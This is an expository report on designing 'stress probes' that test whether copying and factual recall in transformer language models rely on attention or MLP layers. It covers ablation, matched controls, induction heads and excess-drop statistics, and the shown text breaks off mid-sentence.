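# Stress Probes for the Attention and Feed-Forward Pathways of Language Models

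## What a stress probe is and which parts of a transformer it tests

A stress probe is a set of inputs designed to make a language model rely more than usual on one part of its computation, so that researchers can use a hypothesis about that part to predict where the model will fail. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one place in the text to another. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, transform the information at each place separately. Stress probes test claims about how much an ability depends on each of these two pathways.

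Suppose one prompt contains the string "vq7 lom zet 4kd" and an instruction to repeat it, and another reads "The capital of Mongolia is", which the model should continue with "Ulaanbaatar". The string is random, so the training data doesn't help, and the model has to copy each piece from earlier in the prompt into its answer. The second prompt doesn't contain the capital's name, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights. A natural guess is that copying relies on attention and recall relies on the MLP layers, which many researchers treat as stores of facts.

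Some evidence supports the guess. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied a controlled synthetic setting in which some next-word predictions depend on both general word statistics and the particular context. The feed-forward layers tended to learn simple associations, such as which word usually follows which, while the attention layers tended to learn to reason from the context. Their theoretical analysis attributes this difference to noise in the gradients during training. They found similar differences on simple reasoning tasks in Pythia, a family of openly available models. These results show only a tendency, and the architecture makes a cleaner division unlikely.

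### Inside one layer

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

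An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable things. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe them as two circuits. The query-key circuit determines which positions the head reads: it compares a vector from the current position with vectors from that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. The output-value circuit determines what the head writes. If $h_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives it, the head adds

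$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. To continue the random string after "lom", some head has to put its weight on the position of "zet", and its $W_{OV}$ has to carry "zet" over in a form that raises that token's logit. Either step can go wrong without the other. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) draws the same line between selecting a source and transferring its content, and it matters for probe design, because an input that makes selection harder need not make transfer harder.

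An MLP layer applies the same function to the vector at each position. It maps the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinearity, and maps the result back to the original size. In the interpretation Ferrando and colleagues describe, each neuron in the larger space detects a pattern. When the pattern is present, the neuron adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. For example, a group of neurons might respond to a vector encoding "Mongolia" and add something that points towards "Ulaanbaatar". This is a simplification, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An MLP layer has no access to other positions, so it can use only the information already in the vector it is processing.

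Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write a standard layer as two updates:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream at all positions as it enters layer $\ell$, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention adds its output, and $h_\ell$ is the stream as it leaves the layer. The equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that is close to a linear operation plus a constant for any fixed input.

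### Why an input cannot isolate a pathway

Applying the two updates over and over, from the first layer to the last, gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k) \right)$$

The final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, which seems to make the two pathways easier to separate. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix splits the logits in the same way, so each component contributes directly to each token's score.

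Attention and the MLPs are hard to separate because each receives the other's output as part of its input. The MLP in layer $k$ takes $h'_k$, which contains the output of attention in layer $k$ and every layer before it. The attention in layer $k+1$ takes $h_k$, which contains the output of the MLP in layer $k$. So if attention in layer 3 changes, every later MLP receives a different input and computes something different. An MLP's output also cannot be split into a part due to attention and a part due to everything else, because the MLP is nonlinear, and in general $\mathrm{MLP}(a+b)$ does not equal $\mathrm{MLP}(a) + \mathrm{MLP}(b)$. Some model families, such as Pythia, run the two blocks of a layer in parallel, but this only delays the effect of attention on the MLPs by one layer.

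In a model with no attention, the vector at the final position depends only on the final token. Such a model would continue "The capital of Mongolia is" and "The capital of Peru is" identically, because both end in "is", however many facts its MLP layers hold. Recalling a fact from a prompt like this therefore always needs attention. Copying, however, can work without MLPs, at least in a very small model. Barez and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer with no MLP layers that continues the sequence A B C A B with C, using two cooperating attention heads, one of them an "induction head". They note that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

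An input can shift load from one pathway towards the other, but it can't remove either pathway from the computation. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out how far the load has shifted.

### Interventions and what they have found for copying and recall

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, by setting its output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. *Activation patching* copies an activation (an intermediate vector) from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Barez and colleagues cover both with one formula. For a set of components $S$, an input $x$ and a performance measure $M$, the effect of the components is

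$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the model and $\tilde{h}_S$ is whatever replaces the components' normal activations. The choice of $\tilde{h}_S$ is a real choice: zero may be a value that the rest of the model never meets in ordinary use, whereas an average at least resembles normal operation.

A common choice for $M$ is the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. If "Ulaanbaatar" scores 14 and "Astana" scores 11, the difference is 3, which makes the right answer about 20 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^3 \approx 20$). The logit difference suits this work because it changes smoothly even when the model's top answer stays the same, and because it has the same additive form as the logits. The *logit lens* is a separate tool that applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream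 at an intermediate layer, to show which tokens would score highest if computation stopped there. It involves no intervention, and the stream at early layers may not be in a format the matrix can sensibly decode, so Barez and colleagues class its results as correlational.

For copying, the experiments in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) support the attention half of the guess but complicate it. They tested two groups of attention heads in four models, one that copies exact tokens and one that copies concepts. To remove a group, they replaced its heads' outputs with averages over 1,024 documents. In Llama-2-7b, removing the token-copying heads did not affect the model's already low accuracy at giving synonyms, which suggests that meaning travels by another route. The two groups were less clearly separated in OLMo-2-7b, where removing the concept-copying heads also damaged the copying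 of nonsense tokens, and in Pythia-6.9b, where they may be partly fused, possibly because that model was trained on far less text. These results are a good reason to use a random string in a copying task, because a familiar word could reach the answer through the concept heads, and the task would then test something other than exact copying.

The evidence on recall is messier. Earlier work, which *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* summarises, found important contributions from MLP layers at the position of the subject ("Mongolia") and from later attention layers, roughly as the equations would lead one to expect. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares several model families. One of its experiments severed the layers where the measured causal effect was most concentrated, and recorded how far that effect dropped:

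| Model | Drop after severing attention layers | Drop after severing MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |

By these numbers, the MLP layers matter more than the attention layers in every model tested, by the widest factor in Qwen. But a further experiment, which blocked layers during factual prediction itself, found that early attention layers also matter substantially in Qwen and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The two interventions are both reasonable but gave different results for the same model family, and the paper treats the factual-prediction experiment as more reliable for attention. Because of this difference, and because the models are small by current standards, "recall loads the MLP layers" is best treated as a hypothesis to check in each model.

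Researchers can also swap weights instead of activations. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes such a test for a model trained on one set of sequences and then another. If the MLP stores what is specific to each sequence, restoring the MLP weights from before the switch should restore recall of the old sequences, even with the new attention weights in place. If attention stores it, the new attention weights should prevent that recall. This design is good because the two hypotheses predict opposite results for the same swap.

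### What the term means, and what it does not

In this report, a stress probe is a set of inputs designed to put load on one hypothesised part of a model's computation, together with matched control inputs and a predicted result. The term has no settled definition. The project page for *When Models Break Under Pressure* uses "StressProbe" for something unrelated, a monitor that checks a model's hidden states for patterns labelled "anxiety", "helplessness" and so on, and raises a flag before a safety failure.

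In the copying task, for example, the claim might be that attention heads find the next token of the string by matching the tokens just before it. A stress input would add a decoy string, "vq7 lom zet 9pb", that agrees with the target until the last token, so that two positions match equally well. A *matched control* is an input changed as much on the surface, but without the change that should load the pathway. Here, it would add a string of the same length that shares no tokens with the target. If the claim is right, accuracy should fall further with the decoy than with the control, and most of the errors should be "9pb" in place of "4kd". If the model does equally badly with both, the extra length explains the failure, and the result doesn't support the claim about matching.

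Behavioural stress tests lack this structure. In the Stanford lecture *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, Huang uses "stress testing" to mean building a challenging set of inputs, for instance by substituting the names and numbers in a maths problem or adding irrelevant text. In one example, from work by Jia and Liang, a model is given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and asked which city he moved to in 1880. It correctly answers "Prague". Appending the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" changes the answer to "Chicago". This is a real failure, but the test doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. Attention may have selected the wrong city, or an earlier layer may have failed to bind the date to the right person. The same sentence could become part of a stress probe if a researcher first chose one of these explanations as a hypothesis and added a control sentence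 that mentions no rival city.

Some related methods share part of this design. In *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) asked models that handle both images and text to choose between a correct caption and a subtly wrong one. Using only cases where the model chose correctly in both caption orders, they measured how far the wrong caption displaced the model's hidden state just before it answered, compared with a harmless rewording. The wrong caption caused a larger displacement in all three model families they tested. A stress probe needs this kind of comparison with a control, but the study measures movement inside a model that still answers correctly, and Zhao, Han and Hovy explicitly disclaim any causal account of a mechanism.

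*Structural Inference* (2025) introduces "susceptibilities", which are closer to stress probes. A susceptibility is the first-order response of a chosen component, such as an attention head, to a tiny controlled shift in the data distribution. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, the pattern of these responses separated induction heads from other heads. Susceptibilities define mathematically what it means for a kind of data to load a component, but only for infinitesimal shifts, not for the sort of change that makes a model fail.

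### Readout probes, and two misleading names

In most of the literature, "probe" on its own means a *readout probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it, because an activation can carry information that no later layer uses.

In an example from Huang's lecture, a model has to say whether a price falls within a given range. A linear classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the price is above the lower limit, with over 95% accuracy on held-out examples. To establish that the model's answer depends on this comparison, researchers had to swap activations between prompts and check that the answer changed accordingly. A stress probe measures the model's behaviour directly, but a failure alone does not identify the component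 that caused it, so this method also needs an intervention.

The names "MLP probe" and "attention probe" usually refer to the architecture of a readout classifier, not to the pathway being tested. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each classifier takes the residual stream from a single layer near the middle of the model. Their "linear probe" computes a weighted sum at each token and averages the results. Their "MLP probe" replaces the weighted sum with a small MLP. Their "attention probe" passes the activations through an MLP, then learns how much weight each token should get in the average. None of these isolates Gemini's MLP layers or its attention layers, since the residual stream at that point holds the accumulated output of both.

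The term "MLP probe" could also refer to where the activations come from. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* describes separate logistic classifiers for attention outputs and MLP outputs, and a reader could fairly call the second an MLP probe. This comes closer to testing a pathway, but it still measures only what is decodable, and the MLP outputs depend partly on attention. In that paper's one-layer transformer, the attention heads had specialised in fixed positions and supplied the MLP with the context features it used.

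## Writing a hypothesis about a pathway that a test could refute

It's hard to say what result would count against the claim that "attention does the copying." Since only attention moves information between positions, a researcher could attribute any success or failure at copying to it. A stress probe needs a claim that predicts a definite result, different from what would happen if the claim were false.

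Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to turn a claim that no experiment could refute into a testable hypothesis. Their example is the claim that neurons selective for one feature, such as curves, are the "foundation" of how neural networks function. Predicting that such neurons exist is only a weak improvement, because they could exist without mattering. Predicting that removing them lowers accuracy is better. The final version predicts that, on inputs containing the feature, accuracy falls in proportion to how selective the removed neurons are. They also give an alternative hypothesis, that networks rely on patterns spread over many neurons, and describe the result that would favour it.

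The copying claim from the last section, treated in the same way, might become the following (the thresholds are invented):

1. Attention heads in the middle layers find the next token of the string by looking for an earlier place where the same tokens came just before.
2. A decoy string that shares those preceding tokens but ends differently should load this operation.
3. Accuracy on the last token should fall by at least 0.15 more with a decoy than with an unrelated string of the same length, and most of the errors should be the decoy's last token.
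4. The decoy should do no more harm than the unrelated string when the prompt asks for the capital of Mongolia instead.
5. The fall could also come from a harder task, rarer tokens, a longer prompt or an unfamiliar format, and the probe set needs inputs that would expose each of these.
6. The researcher fixes the number of items, the measure, the exclusion rules and the thresholds before looking at any results.

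### Naming the operation

Labels for components are usually less precise than they seem. Earlier work had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that, in a check on 150 text samples, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. It's unclear whether this refutes the label, because the label doesn't include a minimum for how often the head must attend to the previous token.

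The copying claim has a similar gap, because "the same tokens came just before" could mean one token or several. Suppose the target is "vq7 lom zet 4kd". The decoys "hud rik zet 9pb", "hud lom zet 9pb" and "vq7 lom zet 9pb" share with it the last one, two and three tokens before the answer. If the heads match only the last token, all three decoys should do about equal harm. If they match a longer run, the harm should grow with the overlap. Using all three decoys takes little more work than using one, and it distinguishes the two readings.

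Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will impair a model even if the model processes parts of speech several layers later. So a hypothesis that names particular layers should include a prediction that would be false if the operation happened in other layers.

### Deciding beforehand what would count as failure

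If an author sets a numerical threshold beforehand and the claim misses it, the author can't quietly replace the claim with a weaker one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, gives this as the reason for setting such thresholds, and credits them with several of its most useful results, including a negative answer to one of its own conjectures. Without them, a researcher can decide after seeing the results whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, and which conditions to combine. Any of these choices can turn a null result into a positive one, even if the researcher doesn't intend to cheat.

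Li and Sreedhar (2026) give an unusually complete example in *Natural Ungrokking*, although they study training data rather than pathways. They trained small language models (11.5 million parameters) and tracked whether the models used a name to choose a pronoun. In a conflict item such as "Sue cried because", the name calls for "she", but "he" is more common in the training text overall. In the control item "Tom cried because", both the name and the overall frequencies favor "he". In one run on web text, the model scored 0.94 on conflict items by step 925 but fell close to zero by step 3,500, while still scoring 1.00 on the control items.

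The hypothesis also predicts that scores on the control items should not change. If the model had lost the whole construction, its score on them would have fallen too. Li and Sreedhar also tested narrower explanations. The model failed on items that used nouns instead of names as well, so the problem wasn't limited to particular names. Models trained on simple stories kept the rule, and one of them still scored 0.927 when trained with the optimiser settings from the web runs, so the settings alone couldn't explain the loss.

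They committed each threshold and confirmatory prediction to version control before reading the data it concerned. Of 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed (one of them by 0.008) and 8 were unscoreable because a validity check had failed. For example, one edit to the training text also damaged unrelated abilities, so the result for the intended ability meant little. The "unscoreable" category is worth copying because a probe whose controls fail hasn't tested the claim, so recording either a pass or a failure would be wrong.

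A prediction can also come true when the claim is false. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) therefore recommends asking how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent when it is. One way to find out is to try the method on a system whose workings are already known. A researcher could run the decoy probe on the two-layer attention-only model from the last section, which copies by matching, and on a small model built to copy by position instead. If the decoy impairs copying equally in both, the probe can't show whether a model copies by matching.

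*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for clear criteria for success or failure, a stable causal unit, and predictable effects of intervening on that unit. Inputs alone can't supply the last two.

### Building the three kinds of input

Each item in the probe set should yield a base, a stress and a control prompt with the same target string. For the copying claim:

| Input | Extra string in the prompt | What it is for |
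|---|---|---|
| Base | none | Shows whether the model can do the task |
| Stress | vq7 lom zet 9pb | Shares the three tokens before the answer |
| Matched control | hud rik fam 9pb | Same length, position and last token, but no shared tokens before the answer |

This control is slightly stricter than an arbitrary unrelated string, because the wrong answer "9pb" is available in both prompts. It also controls for prompt length and format, since both prompts have the same number of tokens and the extra string sits in the same place with the same punctuation. To rule out token rarity as an explanation, researchers can draw all the strings from one pool of tokens and swap their roles between items, so that each token appears equally often in decoys and controls.

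General difficulty is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because a stress input is meant to make the task harder. One option is to add a second control that is equally hard for a different reason, such as a prompt with enough unrelated strings to lower accuracy as much as the decoy does. If only difficulty matters, the two prompts should produce similar errors, but if heads are matching tokens, "9pb" should dominate the errors only when the decoy is present.

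Any single control could be unusually mild, so it helps to generate perhaps twenty controls per item and test whether the decoy does more harm than nearly all of them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) takes a similar approach to circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections claimed to carry out a task. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on that task. The paper compares a candidate circuit with many random ones, for instance by testing the null hypothesis that the candidate is less faithful than 90% of them.

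### A worked example: captions that conflict with an image

The study by Zhao and colleagues of models that read both images and text has an unusually full set of control conditions. Each item has five captions. The examples here are invented, for a picture of a dog chasing a cat:

| Caption | Example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (the base) | A dog chases a cat | Correct answer and reference point |
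| Preserve | A cat is chased by a dog | Rewrite with the same meaning |
| Lexical | A dog is running after a cat | Separate rewording, to measure the effect of wording |
| Stress | A cat chases a dog | Similar wording, but false |
| Random | Two people are eating lunch | Caption from another item |

The stress captions change an object, an attribute, a relation or the way the parts combine. The set has 11,522 captions for 7,838 images, drawn from three public benchmarks. In a human check of 120 examples, 95.0% of the stress captions passed as valid, but only 88.3% passed as changing a single factor.

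Between 9,068 and 9,785 items per model passed the filter, a correct choice against the stress candidate in both orders. For these, Zhao and colleagues measured the distance of the hidden state from the state in a reference prompt, where the positive caption took the candidate's place:

$$S_k = 1 - \cos(h_k, h_+)$$

Here $h_k$ is the state when the candidate is caption $k$, and $h_+$ is the reference state. The main result is the stress distance minus the lexical distance, averaged over the two orders.

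| Model | Lexical distance | Stress distance | Stress minus lexical | Stress minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 0.0063 | 0.0254 | 0.0190 | −0.0156 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 0.0651 | 0.1332 | 0.0681 | −0.0147 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.1362 | 0.2655 | 0.1293 | 0.0295 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.0003 | 0.0096 | 0.0093 | −0.0016 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.0032 | 0.0413 | 0.0381 | −0.0399 |

The stress caption moved the state further than the lexical one on at least 99.9% of these items in every model. In four of the five models, however, a random, unrelated caption moved the state further than the subtly false one (last column). This fits the claim that a caption moves the state more the more it conflicts with the image, but not the claim that subtle conflicts put a special strain on the model. Zhao and colleagues reasonably treat the random captions as a general reference rather than the main baseline, but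 someone testing either claim should also write down a prediction for the random condition.

They also checked whether the model's confidence could explain the result, since the state just before an answer partly reflects that confidence. After they adjusted for the answer margin and word overlap, the effect stayed positive in every model, but in InternVL3-2B it shrank from 0.0381 to 0.0105. So most of the raw effect in that model may have little to do with meaning.

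Two features of the analysis make the sizes of the distances hard to interpret. For each model, Zhao and colleagues measured the distances at the layer with the strongest stress signal, which they chose using the same data. This tends to inflate the estimates, and they say the figures are not unbiased. Choosing the layer on half of the items and measuring on the other half would avoid the problem. The paper is also inconsistent about the preserve caption, which the main text describes as a separate control and an appendix treats as the reference caption. The comparison therefore has to rely on the lexical caption.

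The study does not name a component, so it lacks the first item in the list above, but a pathway probe can use the same arrangement of conditions.

### Calculating the excess drop

The *excess drop* is the fall in performance from base to stress inputs minus the fall from base to matched controls. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.90 on base inputs, 0.60 on stress inputs and 0.82 on controls (these numbers are invented). Then the excess drop is

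$$(0.90 - 0.60) - (0.90 - 0.82) = 0.30 - 0.08 = 0.22$$

The extra string alone lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the shared tokens lower it by another 22. The base accuracy cancels out of the second figure, which is 0.82 − 0.60. The base inputs are still needed to check that the model can do the task and to measure how much the control lowers accuracy.

With 200 items per condition, and treating the conditions as independent samples, the 95% interval is roughly 0.13 to 0.31. The estimate exceeds the threshold of 0.15 in the list above, but the lower end of the interval doesn't, so the plan should specify which of the two must exceed it. Since the three prompts in each item share a target, it is better to resample whole items, as Zhao and colleagues did 3,000 times for their intervals, and this usually gives a narrower interval.

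Accuracy can't go below zero or above one, which distorts the excess drop at both ends. A floor effect occurs when base accuracy is low. If it is 0.10, it can fall by at most 0.10, however badly the stress input disrupts the pathway. A ceiling effect occurs when the model gets the base items right by a wide margin, because it can then lose most of that margin without making an error.

The logit difference is most useful when accuracy is near its ceiling. Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds that of "9pb" by 6.0 on base inputs, 5.5 on controls and 1.5 on stress inputs (also invented numbers), and the model answers almost every item correctly in all three conditions. The excess drop in accuracy is close to zero, but the excess drop in logit difference is (6.0 − 1.5) − (6.0 − 5.5) = 4.0. The wrong answer has to be the same token in all three conditions, or the subtraction mixes differences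 measured against different wrong answers.

Researchers should also report accuracy. Li and Sreedhar tracked the gap between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he", which equals the logit difference. When they added sentences supporting the pronoun rule to the web text, at the density that sustains the rule in the stories, the average gap turned slightly positive, at +0.16, but accuracy did not recover. In models that had kept the rule, the gap was +2.4 to +3.7. They would have missed the change if they had measured only accuracy, and could have mistaken it for a recovery if they had looked only at the sign of the gap.

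### When one probe set tests several mechanisms

An average excess drop of 0.22 could come from an excess drop of 0.44 on half the items and none on the other half. The claim might then be right about only half the probe set, and the average would not show this.

Most research on circuits takes a similar risk. A researcher picks a task, writes a dataset for it and looks for one circuit that accounts for the whole dataset. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, call this approach hypothesis-driven, because it assumes without testing that the model handles every example in the same way. They examined the assumption on four tasks:

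- indirect object identification, where the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary"
- entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box
- addition
- sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern

The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each used only on tasks it could do reasonably well. GPT-2 scored 0% on addition, for example, so it had no addition ability to explain.

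To find a circuit, Rai and colleagues scored how much each connection in the model contributed to the answer on each example, averaged the scores over the dataset and kept the top 5% of connections. They measured faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit running alone, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit's components ablated too. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. A score below 0 means that it does worse than the ablated model.

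They then deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset. For addition and entity binding in Llama, the results were:

| Dataset used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on each task was nearly useless on the other, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for them. But the mixed dataset produced a single circuit that was as faithful on both tasks as the separate circuits were. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. So the circuit mostly combined two mechanisms, but the faithfulness score did not show this. A mixed dataset doesn't always produce a circuit that works on both tasks. With a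 cruder method of scoring connections, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

A researcher can mix mechanisms by accident even within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, varying the complexity, syntax or kind of words used, and made 136 comparisons between pairs of variants in a given model. In 43 comparisons, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that they partly overlap. In the remaining 7, neither did, which is the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Even a small change to a question can greatly reduce a circuit's faithfulness. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about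 the eighth.

Rai and colleagues' alternative, data-driven circuit discovery, adds a grouping step. It represents each example by the connections that matter most for it, clusters examples with similar profiles and then finds a circuit for each cluster. On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. The results were weaker within tasks. For the 7 pairs in which neither circuit transferred, they set the number of clusters to the number of variants, and the clustering largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random splits. The method assumes that the scores for connections reflect the model's real mechanism, and they treat the clusters as hypotheses.

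Researchers running a stress probe should vary one surface feature at a time, such as the position of the target string or the kind of token in it, and report the excess drop separately for each variant. If the drop appears in only some variants, the claim needs narrowing. Researchers can also use clustering to find groups, but choosing a grouping after seeing the results can make a failed prediction look successful. Either way, the narrower claim needs its own prediction and a fresh set of inputs.

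## Building probes for the attention pathway

Copying is a good place to start with attention, because researchers know one mechanism for it in detail. Suppose a prompt contains A B, then some other tokens, then A again, and the model predicts B. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this prediction, as in the small attention-only model described earlier:

1. At the position of B, a *previous-token head* reads the token just before it and adds a record to the residual stream: this position follows an A.
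2. At the second A, an *induction head* in a later layer compares the current token with these records. The record at B's position matches, so that position gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head carries the identity of B over to the second A and writes it into the residual stream there, which raises B's logit.

The second step determines where the induction head looks, and the third determines what it writes.

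Olsson and colleagues described this pair of heads in 2022 and linked it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, credit them with the discovery. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, later tested the link by changing the training data of small Pythia models. They estimated which training samples contributed most to forming the induction heads, then deleted or duplicated those samples, which made up at most 10% of the data. Deleting them slowed the heads' formation and worsened in-context learning, while duplicating them had the opposite effects. Deleting or duplicating random samples had little effect on the heads. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the chosen samples could also have helped in-context learning in some other way.

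### A copying probe and its score

To build a copying probe, a researcher can draw a span of random tokens, add a separator and repeat the span. Sabry and Belz draw from the middle 90% of the vocabulary list, which avoids special and rare tokens, and use a single space as the separator. From the second token of the repeat onwards, the earlier copy determines every correct token.

A useful control repeats the same tokens in a scrambled order. Every token in the second half has still appeared before, but the token that followed it last time no longer predicts the next one. A model that only raises the probability of tokens already in the prompt would do about equally well on both versions, whereas a model that copies by matching should do much better on the ordered one.

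A repeated random string resembles some of a language model's training data. The training samples that Chen and colleagues found most influential for induction heads were highly repetitive, such as XML with recurring tags, LaTeX source and one text that just repeated "Aczg".

The same prompts also give each head an *induction score*. Sabry and Belz define it as

$$\mathrm{Score}_I(\ell,h) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=0}^{L-2} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t_i,\,m_{i+1}}\right]$$

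where $L$ is the length of the span, $t_i$ is the position of its token $i$ in the repeat, $m_{i+1}$ is the position of the following token in the original, and $A^{(\ell,h)}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. The outer average runs over all the probes. For the prompt A B C D, A B C D, the score averages three weights: from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8.

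Sabry and Belz used 50,000 probes with spans of 500 tokens. At that length, a head that spread its weight evenly over all available positions would score only about 0.001, so even a modest score is well above what uniform attention would produce.

Their recipe has two small problems. First, a span of 500 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of about 50,000 should contain roughly three pairs of identical tokens, and each pair gives the head two positions to attend to. Drawing the tokens without replacement avoids this. Second, the correct position is always 500 tokens back, so a head that attended there regardless of content would get a perfect score. Such a head is unlikely in an ordinary model, but varying the span length is an easy way to rule it out.

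### A high score doesn't show that the model relies on the head

Sabry and Belz built the probes to test whether extra copying exercises in the training data lead a model to develop stronger induction heads, and whether the model then depends on them.

Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for every model of a given size. One version of each was trained only on natural text. The others were also trained on short snippets made of a random 20-token span followed by a repeat of it. The repeat ran forwards, backwards or in a randomly chosen direction. The chance of inserting a snippet before a natural example started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. They tested with 500-token spans so that a head could not score well merely by having learned the training format.

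They then took the best-scoring head in each layer and counted how many had a positive induction score. The snippet column below shows the best-performing snippet version at each size.

| Model size | Natural text only | With snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 billion | 7 | 8 |
| 1 billion | 12 | 6 |

At the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads also appeared two or three layers earlier in the snippet models. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had more of these heads and higher early peaks, so Sabry and Belz's description of the snippets as reliably increasing induction activity fits only the smaller models.

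The extra activity did little to improve performance. On 14 standard benchmarks, the versions performed about equally. On 19 simpler tasks with ten examples in the prompt, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the versions were again about equal at the smaller sizes, but the largest natural-text model clearly beat its snippet-trained counterparts. When Sabry and Belz removed the highest-scoring heads, the natural-text models lost the largest share of their performance on these tasks at every size.

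At 1 billion parameters, the model with the stronger signature also relied on it more, as one would naively expect. But in the smaller models, which matter more here, the pattern was different. At 0.13 and 0.5 billion, the snippet models had the earlier and slightly more widespread signature but relied on their top heads less. Sabry and Belz suggest that the early snippets recruited several heads that could copy and back each other up. They didn't track the heads during training, so this is a guess. The snippets also displaced some natural text, and the snippet models were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size, which may explain some of the differences.

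A probe designer can use the induction score to find candidate heads, but needs separate evidence to claim that the model depends on them.

### What an attention score leaves out

A more basic limit is that the induction score uses only the attention weights, so it measures where a head attends but not what it writes. Two heads with identical attention patterns get the same score even if one raises the logit of the copied token and the other lowers it. Sabry and Belz describe "copy-suppression" heads, which make a repeated token less likely.

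Sabry and Belz's test for backward copying shows how this can matter. In a backward copy, the token after D should be C, which came just before D in the original span. They scored each head by how much attention it puts on the earlier occurrence of the current token, here the earlier D. A head attending there could copy backward if a previous-token head had already recorded C at D's position. But a head with the same attention pattern might only write "D" again, and a head that read directly from C's position would get no credit. The scores were very low, at most about 0.04, even in models trained on reversed snippets. This is decent evidence that the models had no heads of the kind measured, but weaker evidence that they had no mechanism for backward copying.

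Chen and colleagues use a measure that includes the write. At each position $t$ in a repeated random sequence, they find the latest earlier occurrence of the current token and call the token after it the copy target, $y_t$. They then compute how much the head's output directly adds to the target's logit:

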